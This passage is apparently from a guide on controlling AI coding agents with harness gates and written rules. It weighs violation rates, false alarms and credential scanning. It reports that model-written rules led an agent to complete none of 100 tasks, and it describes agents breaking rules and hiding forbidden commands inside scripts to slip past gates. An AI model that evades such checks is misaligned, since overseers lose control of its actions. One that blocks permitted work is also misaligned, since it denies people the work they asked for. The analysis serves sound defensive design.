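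A gate that enforces its rules exactly can still stop nearly all useful work if the rules are badly chosen. Zhao and colleagues also ran AgentSpec on WebShop with rules that a model had written. The agent completed none of its 100 tasks, while a plain agent without those rules completed 12. AgentSpec's own developers might have obtained better rules.

### The model's share

Some rules have to stay with the model because no program can recognise what they forbid. Rule 4 requires judging the purpose of a change, and the agent is well placed to do that while it is still choosing a design. A written rule also covers cases nobody listed. For example, an agent that understands why Rule 1 exists may avoid a different command that triggers the same rebuild.

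Including a rule in the instruction file can help even when the harness enforces it. If the agent knows the rule and the permitted alternative, it may never make the forbidden call, which avoids a refusal and a retry. The line should be short, since the rules-file experiments found that written rules can also make an agent worse at its task.

The strongest argument for trusting the model more is that better models may break rules less often, leaving fewer violations for a gate to stop. A new model might, for example, cross a boundary in only 3% of the situations that encourage it to.

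That rate is still far from "never". By the earlier formula for rare violations, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent situations of this kind is about 95%. Ordinary coding may produce fewer such situations than a test designed to provoke violations, but a model may also behave differently in real use. The rate also applies to only one model, so a developer who switches models has to measure it again.

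A gate and a well-behaved model work best together. If the model attempts a forbidden action in 3% of situations and the gate independently misses 1% of attempts, a violation gets through in 0.03% of situations. Over 1,000 situations, the chance of at least one violation is about 26%. Without the gate, it would be almost certain. But the two may not fail independently, because a model that hides a command inside a script breaks the rule in a way the gate is more likely to miss.

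As models improve, a larger share of a gate's alarms will be false, because there will be fewer real violations to find. For Rule 2, where a violation wastes only a little time, blocking may eventually waste more time than it saves, and the developer could then rely on the written rule. A Rule 3 violation can waste much more time. Suppose a leaked credential wastes a week of work, or 2,400 minutes, and a needless block wastes five minutes. If the scanner catches 90% of credentials and wrongly flags 1% of clean commits, blocking saves time overall as long as more than about one commit in 43,000 contains a credential.
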